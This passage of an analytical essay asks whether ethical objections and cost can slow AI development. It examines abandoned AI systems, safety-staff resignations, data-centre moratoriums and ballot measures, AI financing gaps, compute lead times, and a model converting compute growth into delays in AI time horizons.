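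The two columns give nearly opposite impressions of how much ethics matters. The repository records harm, so its abandoned systems were almost certain to be ones that somebody had objected to. Owners abandoned 77 of the 91 after the systems were already in use, when an objection can end the use but can't prevent the research. The survey included projects that ended earlier, most of them because of technical trouble. In all three survey cases that involved ethical concerns, the respondent also reported technical trouble, so none shows a project stopping on ethical grounds alone. Seventeen cases from volunteers can't establish a rate, but they suggest that counting public scandals exaggerates how often ethical concerns stop a project.

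Even among public controversies, abandonment seems to be rare. The 91 cases make up about 4% of the repository, although some owners may have dropped a system without anyone recording it. Many of the cases that Chappidi and Singh excluded involved systems that came back. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme called Safe City and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants and kept the rest.

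The reasons an organisation gives for withdrawing a system can also mislead. Critics attacked Alpaca, Stanford University's language model, for producing misinformation, but when Stanford withdrew it, the spokesperson's statement mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. Chappidi and Singh suggest that cost may persuade an organisation to drop a system where an ethical argument would not. An objector could therefore do better by pointing to the likely cost of a lawsuit than by arguing that the system is wrong.

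Nearly all the survey cases were applications, such as a chatbot for people seeking public assistance or a tool for detecting fraud. One organisation gave up building its own large language model for technical, organisational and financial reasons, and found it cheaper or easier to outsource the work. That probably meant more business for a bigger developer. Abandonment on ethical grounds has mostly limited particular uses of AI, and these cases show little sign that it has slowed the development of frontier models.

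### Staff who leave and customers who refuse

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". People had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this time important staff who were staying at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view. One of them was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, the research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

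David Robinson's departure from OpenAI followed within a month. He had spent three and a half years there and had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not nearly careful enough and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Simon (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* that he blames the company's culture. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The News International also states in a subheading that OpenAI was pausing training at the time. A pause would be much stronger evidence of slowing than a resignation, but the subheading is weak support for one because it gives neither a reason nor a length.

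A resignation could slow a company if the person were hard to replace, but a single researcher rarely is. Companies may also be coming to depend less on any individual. If AI is now driving most of the acceleration in research, as METR staff think, a company could lose more people before it slowed down. Resignations could even speed up development, because the people who leave over safety are the ones who would have argued for delay. Hubinger agreed with the warning but stayed, so the company still has a worried employee on staff but also still benefits from his skills.

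Staff have more influence when they act together. Chappidi and Singh cite research on technology workers who organised to halt contracts they found objectionable, often military ones. A successful refusal ends one company's part in a project, but the customer can look for another supplier. To slow development itself, a large share of the researchers at several leading companies would have to refuse at about the same time. Two resignations are far fewer than that. They have probably mainly affected the public and politicians, who now hear the warning from people who have seen the work from inside.

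When customers refuse AI, companies tend to change their products. HireVue, for example, kept its software but dropped the facial analysis. Actors' and writers' unions have fought for limits on how employers use AI in their work, and these limits can shape what developers build. But some customers want AI despite warnings. One of Chappidi and Singh's respondents had warned that a system for extracting details from leases might invent things, and the client still wanted an AI solution first. Customers' refusals would slow development only if the leading companies lost a good deal of revenue, and public hostility to AI does not necessarily reduce sales.

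### From the pause letter to the White House accord

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

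No leading developer announced the six-month pause the letter's signatories wanted, and no government imposed one. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, that July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he also criticised the letter, so it is hard to attribute the lack of training to it. Governments took up the concern in a milder form. In July 2023 seven companies gave President Biden's White House voluntary commitments to test their models before release, and in November Britain held its AI Safety Summit. The letter may have helped to put AI risk on the political agenda.

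Something similar happened on 29 September 2026, three weeks after the news of Coxon's resignation, when President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the accord is a set of voluntary commitments and that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of every kind. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

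An auditor who finds a serious fault might hold up a release for weeks. But none of these deadlines requires a company to train a smaller model or start later, and a company can break a voluntary promise. How much the accord slows development will depend on the minimum standards and whether anyone outside the companies can enforce them. The timing doesn't show that the resignations caused the accord, since voters were already angry about AI by the summer.

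Congress could go further by prohibiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. Minevich (2026), in *What the midterm results actually mean for the future of AI*, an opinion article written after the November elections, points to two bills that would do this, one from Representative Ro Khanna and the other from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Such a law would restrict research directly, unlike most of the measures that Minevich expects, such as compulsory testing, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and stricter liability. He predicts that Congress will pass much of this, with Trump's veto as the main uncertainty. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a ban on self-improvement looks unlikely before 2029 unless Trump supports it.

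National law is the only one of these routes that could end a line of research across a whole country, but researchers and companies can leave. Chappidi and Singh describe "regulatory flight", in which organisations choose not to develop a technology where the rules are strict. Minevich thinks a slower American buildout would narrow the country's lead over China without losing it, because the United States is still ahead in chips, capital and talent. That seems reasonable for a modest slowdown, but less so for a ban lasting years, because those advantages depend partly on people and money staying where the work is legal.

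### Blocking data centres

A town can block a data centre, even though it can't forbid a training run. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes how such local opposition could slow the whole industry. In this scenario, voters turn against data centres because of electricity bills, water use, ugly buildings and fear for their jobs. Democrats compete to impose restrictions, and Republicans back away from an industry they used to champion. With fewer data centres, AI companies run short of the compute they need to improve their models, and investors begin to doubt that the spending will pay off.

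Political opposition to data centres is already well under way. Local governments in the United States passed 173 moratoriums on data centres in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025, according to Bommarito's data in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026). By October there were more than 300. Fortune (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 projects in 2025. Cancellations rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, and there were more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026.

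States have also begun to act. New York has paused permits for the largest data centers for one year. Maine's legislature voted to bar permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill. She did so because it made no exception for one project with strong local support, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. In Pennsylvania, the House voted 134 to 68 to write the governor's standards for developers into law, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). When the Senate didn't act, Governor Josh Shapiro, who had boasted of a $20 billion Amazon investment a year earlier, signed an executive order with strict new requirements.

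On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and Trapnell confirms that all but one went against the industry. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five communities there, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres outright, and four more banned those that use over 25 megawatts. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments, including data centres.

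Not all 40 communities banned data centres. Some of the measures in Illinois and New Jersey only asked for voters' advice, and one in Wisconsin requires a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. The issue is also likely to be heated already in places that hold such votes. But opposition is common elsewhere too. Minevich cites an NBC News exit poll in which about three-quarters of voters opposed a data centre in their own community, and a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans did.

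Construction has continued despite local moratoriums on data centers. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked each project in areas with moratoriums, as Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports. Those areas had about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor), but only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. Most moratoriums didn't cause delays because the site was just outside the town, the developer already had permission, or construction was due to start after the moratorium expired.

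SemiAnalysis forecasts 38 gigawatts of new American capacity in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware, while Davis and Olson put the firm's forecast at possibly more than 50. The delayed projects amount to about 5 or 6% of a year's additions on either figure. Davis and Olson also report that nearly half the 2027 capacity is already at an advanced stage of construction.

That audit probably understates the backlash's eventual effect. It came out before the November votes and leaves out a pause in Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop approving new grid connections until the state completes an audit. Developers choose sites and get permits well before they build, so moratoriums passed in mid-2026 would mostly affect capacity due in 2028 or later.

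Texas matters especially because it has one of the country's highest concentrations of planned and unfinished data centres. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). A long statewide pause would affect far more capacity than dozens of votes in small Ohio towns.

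People have sometimes overestimated delays to AI development or misidentified their cause. In spring 2026, several news outlets reported that half of that year's American data-centre capacity faced delay or cancellation. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traced the claim to a Bloomberg article about dependence on Chinese electrical parts, which is unrelated to ethics. Local opposition has helped delay Project Jupiter, a $165 billion development in New Mexico, but so have problems with permits and power supply, and nobody has worked out how much of the delay each caused.

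When a community blocks a project, the developer can look for another site. That is a complete success for residents who were worried about their own water supply, but it achieves almost nothing for someone worried about catastrophe, because the company trains the same model a few hundred miles away. Relocation becomes harder as more states impose limits, but the industry has powerful allies. Levy (2026) reports in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* that President Trump has come to the industry's defence, and Bommarito notes that state legislatures are considering laws to override local moratoriums.

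Even a national shortage of sites would slow research without ending it. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the effective compute available for AI grows by a factor of about 11 each year. This combines three factors: about 1.5 from better chips, 2.5 from growing investment and 3 from more efficient algorithms. If opposition held investment flat, better chips and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year. Companies short of compute could also reserve more of it for research by raising prices or rationing customers' access, in which case the public would notice the shortage before researchers did.

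Local opponents may settle for better terms. Minevich thinks many would accept data centres that pay for their own grid upgrades, publish their water and energy use, and cut consumption when demand peaks. He cites a Duke University estimate that the existing American grid could take about 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their consumption by 0.25% over the year. Meta has announced a $1 billion fund, with planned spending on teachers, police and fire departments, and OpenAI is courting local officials. Where such offers work, the objection raises the cost of a data centre but doesn't stop construction. Companies have much less to offer people who object to what the data centre is for.

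## How can cost slow AI development, and by how much?

Even a developer with every permit it needs has to pay for training runs, experiments, running models for customers, data centres and electricity. A shortage of money affects these expenses differently.

### What the money buys

Developers usually spend more on experiments than on the training run that then builds a new model at full scale. In the experiments, researchers test ideas on smaller models to learn which are worth including, and much of this work never reaches a product. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes in one calculation that training takes only about a tenth of a developer's research compute, based on an analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending. A company short of money could therefore cut experiments to protect its next big training run, but it would have fewer new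 ideas for the run after that.

Every use of a finished model costs money. Customers pay some of this cost, but serving them takes chips that could be used for research, so a popular product can leave fewer chips for experiments. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, reported in November 2026 that demand for running models had grown faster than expected.

Data centres require a lot of money up front. Hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre cost nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Electricity is cheap by comparison. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $610 million at an assumed seven cents each. Epoch AI estimates the investment for a site of roughly that size at $10 billion to $30 billion. An unfinished power plant is more likely to delay a project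 than the price of electricity is.

Estimates of industry-wide AI spending depend heavily on what the forecaster counts. In May, Gartner (2026) put worldwide AI spending for the year at $2.59 trillion. Its November forecast for 2027 is $4 trillion, a rise of 47.5%, which implies about $2.7 trillion for 2026. Infrastructure makes up about $1.6 trillion of that, but Gartner counts both servers and rented computing as infrastructure, so some of the same chips probably appear twice. AI servers alone come to $527.6 billion. Frontier developers' budgets are far smaller. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute was roughly $13 billion in mid-2025, up from about $6 billion a year earlier.

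### Who pays for it

A developer can pay for compute with revenue, loans, or money from selling shares. Loans and share sales only postpone the need for revenue, because lenders expect repayment and shareholders expect profits. Cost starts to limit development when lenders and shareholders stop believing the revenue will come.

In October, Gartner estimated that the owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) quotes Gartner's forecast that capital spending will be nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. Gartner expects at most $3.6 trillion in AI revenue to reach the owners through 2030, at least $4.9 trillion less than they need.

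The $3.6 trillion is only part of what customers will pay for AI. Gartner expects no more than 30% of AI revenue to reach the owners of the infrastructure, and much of the rest to go to companies that sell models and applications. A company that owns data centres and also sells models can keep both parts. Hong's figure of $4.4 trillion for total AI revenue "by 2030" must refer to that year alone, because 30% of it is only $1.3 trillion. For a 30% share to equal $3.6 trillion, total revenue would have to be $12 trillion.

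Timing also explains some of the gap. Gartner expects annual spending to approach $2 trillion by 2030, and a data centre that opens that year will have earned very little by December. The firm thinks owners could reach the 12% return at the end of 2032 at the earliest. But chips lose value quickly, so owners can't wait indefinitely. Gartner warns that they may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure by the end of 2030 if spending continues at its current pace. The chips would still work after a write-down, and a developer that bought them from a bankrupt owner might run experiments more cheaply. Development would slow later, when investors were no longer willing to finance new data centres.

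Investors lost some confidence in November 2026. On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, was down 5.9% with trading still under way and heading for a loss of more than $2 trillion in market value. An index of chipmakers fell by as much as 11.2% during the day. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, connects the fall with voters' rejection of data centres. Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, report another sharp fall on 20 November, when the S&P 500, a broader index, lost 3.7% and closed more than 10% below its record of 6 October, while chipmakers lost 10.7%.

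Shares in companies that depend on outside finance fell most. On 5 November Amazon and Alphabet were down 2.5% and 2%, while CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI chips, were down 12% and 15%. Both had lost at least half their value since early October. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. Rising interest rates had made borrowing harder for these smaller cloud companies since late summer. If outside finance becomes unavailable, they will probably be the first to stop building.

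A fall in share prices doesn't take back money that a company has already raised. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November in the largest offering ever. The shares fell 9.1% the next day to $88.30, still above the offer price of $83. Investors also had other worries, including a scandal at Nvidia, whose shares had dropped more than 25% since it broke. But most shares outside technology rose on 20 November, so a general fear of recession is a poor explanation for that day's fall. The evidence for November is enough to conclude that finance became more expensive for some builders, but not that any leading developer had to cut back its research.

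### Why bigger projects take longer

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute would soon grow more slowly even if investors stayed interested. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once, because the returns are too uncertain. They would rather pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide again. Each round takes longer as the investments grow, because developers can no longer rent or buy everything they need and have to build some of it. Epoch AI calls the time from planning a project to deploying the resulting model the *lead time*.

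| Developer's investment in compute | Main thing to wait for | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
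| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

In these estimates, lead time grows by about a year for every tenfold rise in compute. In 2025 OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

The delay can reach five years, even though a trillion dollars is less than two tenfold increases away, because delays accumulate over successive rounds of investment. Suppose each round multiplies the stock by 2.2 and the first takes a year. Reaching a trillion dollars takes a little over five rounds. If each round is longer than the last, at the rate of one extra year per tenfold increase, the rounds take nine or ten years altogether. Epoch AI isn't entirely consistent about this rate. In a later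 caveat, it refers to eight months per tenfold increase and suggests that four months is plausible. With four months, the same rough calculation gives a date of about 2032.

The argument depends on investors waiting, and in 2026 they mostly haven't. According to Epoch AI, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief in early 2024 when Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure. Gartner now expects the industry to spend about that much between 2026 and 2030, and it forecasts an 81% rise in spending on AI servers in 2027, although revenue is far behind. Gartner published that forecast a week before the fall of 20 November, so investors may yet start waiting.

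Developers can also shorten lead times. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, and a company can apply for permits before it has the money to build. Developers can also give the next training run a larger share of their existing compute. Epoch AI thought this could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two after growth in total compute slowed.

### From compute to time horizons

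Whitfill and colleagues offer a way to convert slower growth in compute into a delay in what AI can do. They start from *effective compute*, which is the compute in a training run, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. If A doubles, a run of the same size achieves what previously took one twice as large. The time horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Better algorithms come from experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

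dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much extra experiments speed up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find once researchers have found the easy ones.

Let g stand for the growth rate of a quantity. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

g(A) = k × E^λ / A^β

If E^λ grows faster than A^β, algorithmic progress speeds up, which makes A^β catch up. If it grows more slowly, progress slows down. Either way, g(A) moves towards the rate at which the two grow equally fast:

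g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

From the first equation, the time horizon grows at the rate g(Y) = γ × [g(C) + g(A)], where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. Finally, suppose that training and experiments keep the same shares of total research compute, R, so that all three grow at one rate. Then:

g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(R)

Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that is possible only if γ stayed constant, so the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of research compute. If research compute grew at half the rate, the time horizon would too.

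Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, ten times as much training compute would multiply the time horizon by about 2.8 if algorithms didn't change. Ten times as much compute for both training and experiments would eventually multiply it by nearly eight, because the algorithms would improve too.

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant using Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open-weight models. Models in the same family differ in size but have almost the same algorithms, so if γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They inferred most of the time horizons from the models' scores on other tests. They measured Llama directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

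With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and test, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points. The lines flattened towards the top, possibly because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same body of text, which was probably too little for the largest. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%.

Some flattening may be real. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which γ falls as compute grows. It fitted slightly better, at 97%, and increased the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon from two years to seven. Two model families, both from 2024, aren't enough to settle which version is right, and Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the test as decisive. The test also checks only the link between effective compute and time horizons, not the claim that experiments determine the pace of algorithmic progress.

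The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. In the forecast, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly, which delays a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

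### What halving the growth rate would do

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Going from a time horizon of 1 hour to 167 hours takes about 7.4 doublings (log2(167)), or 4.3 years at seven months per doubling. If compute grows at half its former rate, each doubling takes 14 months and the total is 8.6 years.

A one-month horizon is only 2.6 doublings away from the 27-hour horizon of November 2026. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach it in about 9 months, around September 2027. At half speed, it would take about 19 months, until around June 2028, which is still earlier than Whitfill and colleagues expected with no slowdown. A given percentage slowdown causes a much shorter delay when AI is improving quickly and the milestone is near.

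Growth in compute could halve without a financial crash. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment grows 2.5-fold a year and chips improve 1.5-fold a year, which implies that compute grows 3.75-fold a year. Gartner forecasts that annual spending will rise from nearly $1 trillion in 2026 to nearly $2 trillion in 2030, or about 19% a year on average. With the same improvement in chips, compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year, which is 44% of the earlier rate on the logarithmic scale used in the model.

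| Growth in compute | Horizon growth compared with trend | From 1 hour to 167, at a 7-month doubling | From 27 hours to 167, at a 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| On trend (3.75-fold a year) | 100% | 4.3 years | 9 months |
| Half the trend rate | 50% | 8.6 years | 19 months |
| Spending up 19% a year, chips still improving | 44% | 9.9 years | 22 months |
| Flat spending, chips still improving | 31% | 14 years | 31 months |

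These are illustrations. Gartner's figures cover the whole industry, and a developer could devote a larger share of its compute to research. The model also exaggerates the immediate effect of a sudden cut, because algorithmic progress takes time to fall to its new rate.

The last row depends on whether algorithms improve more slowly when experiments become scarce. If Genewein and colleagues' threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency continued regardless of compute, flat spending would reduce the growth of effective compute by only about 38%, and models would reach the one-month horizon in 15 months instead of 31. Flat spending therefore causes a delay of about 6 months if algorithmic progress continues at that rate, and about 21 months if it slows with compute.

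### The model against the evidence of 2026

Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons now double every 3.6 months. That is almost twice as fast as from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's research compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate until 2025, so for that relationship to hold, its compute would now have to grow about tenfold a year. Gartner expects infrastructure spending to rise 53% in 2027. One developer can expand much faster than the industry, but probably not tenfold in a year.

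A change in training methods may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI tested several curves against four measures of AI capability and found that progress had sped up on three of them, including time horizons. The best fit used separate lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. The constant linking compute to time horizons may therefore have increased. Halving the growth of compute would still halve the growth of time horizons, but from a higher starting rate. The constant may also change in future.

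More evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text. *Loss* measures how poor its predictions are on text kept back from training, so lower is better. *Perplexity* expresses loss as a number of choices. A perplexity of two means the model is as uncertain as if it had to pick between two equally likely fragments. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives loss figures for 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

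In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. Extra compute usually brings diminishing returns in loss, so a sharp acceleration suggests that OpenAI found better methods, used far more compute, or both.

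The bend that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found could also reflect a single catch-up. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved its problems and put two years of research into one model around March 2026, close to the date of the bend. The earlier data fit this account well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they are almost three years apart. He nevertheless thinks the figures make further acceleration more likely. He also mentions two things that could distort the curve: OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the test sample is small.

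Time horizons grew throughout the years in which OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved, so loss misses a large part of progress. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that one reason is that loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026, in Swedish) reports that OpenAI's loss data break from their earlier trend, but two broader indices of capability, ECI and MCI, don't. METR researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how well they use a longer output.

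Losses therefore don't disprove the model of Whitfill and colleagues, which is about time horizons. But if gw is right, they show that research doesn't turn into better models as smoothly as the equations imply. A company can spend heavily for two years with little improvement in pretraining, then improve a great deal in a few months. A slowdown in compute could likewise have a delayed effect, because a developer would still have ideas it had already tested to use.

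### If AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that only compute limits algorithmic progress. In an appendix, they add a second limit, the number of human researchers, which has grown about 1.6-fold a year at OpenAI. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, assuming that people do the research.

If AI systems did it instead, better algorithms would increase the supply of researchers, because the same chips could run more or better AI workers. Take the appendix's equation, in which research labour has a weight α of about 0.67 and experiments have the rest. Suppose the amount of labour grows in step with effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency would then settle at a growth rate of:

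g(A) = (λ/β) × g(R) / (1 − α × λ/β)

With the values above, this is about 2.6 times the growth rate of compute, up from 0.95 times in the original model. Time horizons would grow about 1.85 times as fast for the same growth in compute. That is close to the actual acceleration in 2026, but the match may be a coincidence, since the calculation assumes AI has taken over all research labour.

Slower growth in compute would still slow AI in this version, unless α × λ/β reaches 1. The denominator would then fall to zero, and no steady rate would exist. Progress would reinforce itself and accelerate even if compute stopped growing, which researchers call a *software-only singularity*. Whitfill and colleagues say that their model rules this out. With α at 0.67, such a singularity would require a λ/β of about 1.5 instead of 0.95, but estimates of these quantities are so rough that the gap is only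 weak evidence against it.

The equation also lets labour substitute for experiments without limit. If every promising idea needs a large test, a million AI researchers would mostly be waiting for chips, and cost would still limit the pace of development. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers one reason to expect this, which is that some improvements help very little in small models and a lot in large ones. A developer without growing compute would get less from them. He agrees that this works against a software-only singularity, but guesses that the effect is small given how companies probably measure their progress.

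Gains in training efficiency may come more from better data than from better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of public training methods and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models and methods only 3.7 times. If the two multiply, efficiency rose about 1.9-fold a year. That is well below the 3.5-fold that Whitfill and colleagues infer from time horizons, although Whitfill's range of uncertainty runs from roughly 2 to 37. Patel and Han's experiments were small and covered only pretraining. If the result holds for frontier models, a developer short of compute could still make progress by paying for better data.

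The best evidence about actual AI-driven research comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration there. But METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

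*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's page of comments that now extends to METR's assessment, proposes a different cause for the acceleration. Each company may have sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, before AI agents were good enough to help much with research, so the timing favours this explanation. Anthropic's did so in late 2025, which fits either explanation. If reinforcement learning was the cause, the faster pace may continue, but there is less reason to expect AI to increase it further, and compute would remain a firm limit.

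### When objections become costs

Opponents of AI can make it more expensive without stopping it. Suppose a developer has put $10 billion into a data centre when a moratorium halts construction for a year. If its investors require the 12% return in Gartner's calculation, the delay costs $1.2 billion, even if the building is finished as planned. Any chips the developer has already bought are also a year closer to being obsolete.

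Permits can take much longer than that. Environmental reviews under American federal law averaged about 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018, according to Epoch AI, which expected them to matter less in the political climate of 2025. The November elections make that assumption less safe. Complying with safety rules mainly takes time, since testing a model costs little compared with training it. At the pace of late 2026, a three-month review before release would leave public models almost one doubling behind. It wouldn't slow research inside the company unless the rules also stopped staff from using the new model.

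Objections can also make money harder to raise. According to Reuters, UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the data-centre capacity that the United States is expected to add in 2028, and investors sold AI shares partly for that reason. As a rough estimate of the direct effect, a developer whose compute would have grown 2.2-fold that year would see it grow 1.84-fold if it lost 30% of the addition. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, time horizons would then grow at 77% of their normal rate, putting AI a little under three months behind by the end of the year. Pauses would delay AI by years only if they lasted much longer, spread abroad, or frightened investors away from projects that nobody opposes.

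Adding the delay from objections to the delay from cost would usually overstate the total. If permit problems and a lack of finance would each stop 30% of planned data centres, together they would stop 30% if they affect the same projects, 51% if they are independent, and 60% only if no project has both. Considerable overlap is likely, because lenders avoid projects that may not get a permit. Waiting times overlap as well. A developer that needs two years to get a power plant built loses no extra time if the town spends one of those years approving the site.

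Opposition and cost could sometimes slow AI development by more than the sum of their separate effects. After the midterms, investors also sold shares in companies that make chips and power equipment. If they demand higher returns from the whole industry, opposition in one state makes construction more expensive in every other state. But a shortage of compute also raises its price, so owners of finished data centres could charge more. That would help close Gartner's revenue gap and make it easier for those owners to finance the next site that gets a permit.

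## Have ethical concern and cost slowed other technologies?

Nuclear power shows how objections can raise a technology's costs over several decades. Cost probably mattered more than objections in slowing supersonic airliners, but it mattered much less in slowing human cloning and heritable gene editing (changing an embryo's DNA so that its descendants inherit the change).

### Nuclear power

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear plants to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but they have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. Jeffrey Heninger makes this comparison in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. Construction on every American power reactor now running began in 1978 or earlier, except for two in Georgia that were started in 2013.

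Heninger's case study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), describes how local protests stopped a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s. Similar campaigns grew into national organisations. They never won a national ban, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Utilities stopped ordering them, so builders got less practice and had little chance to bring the price down.

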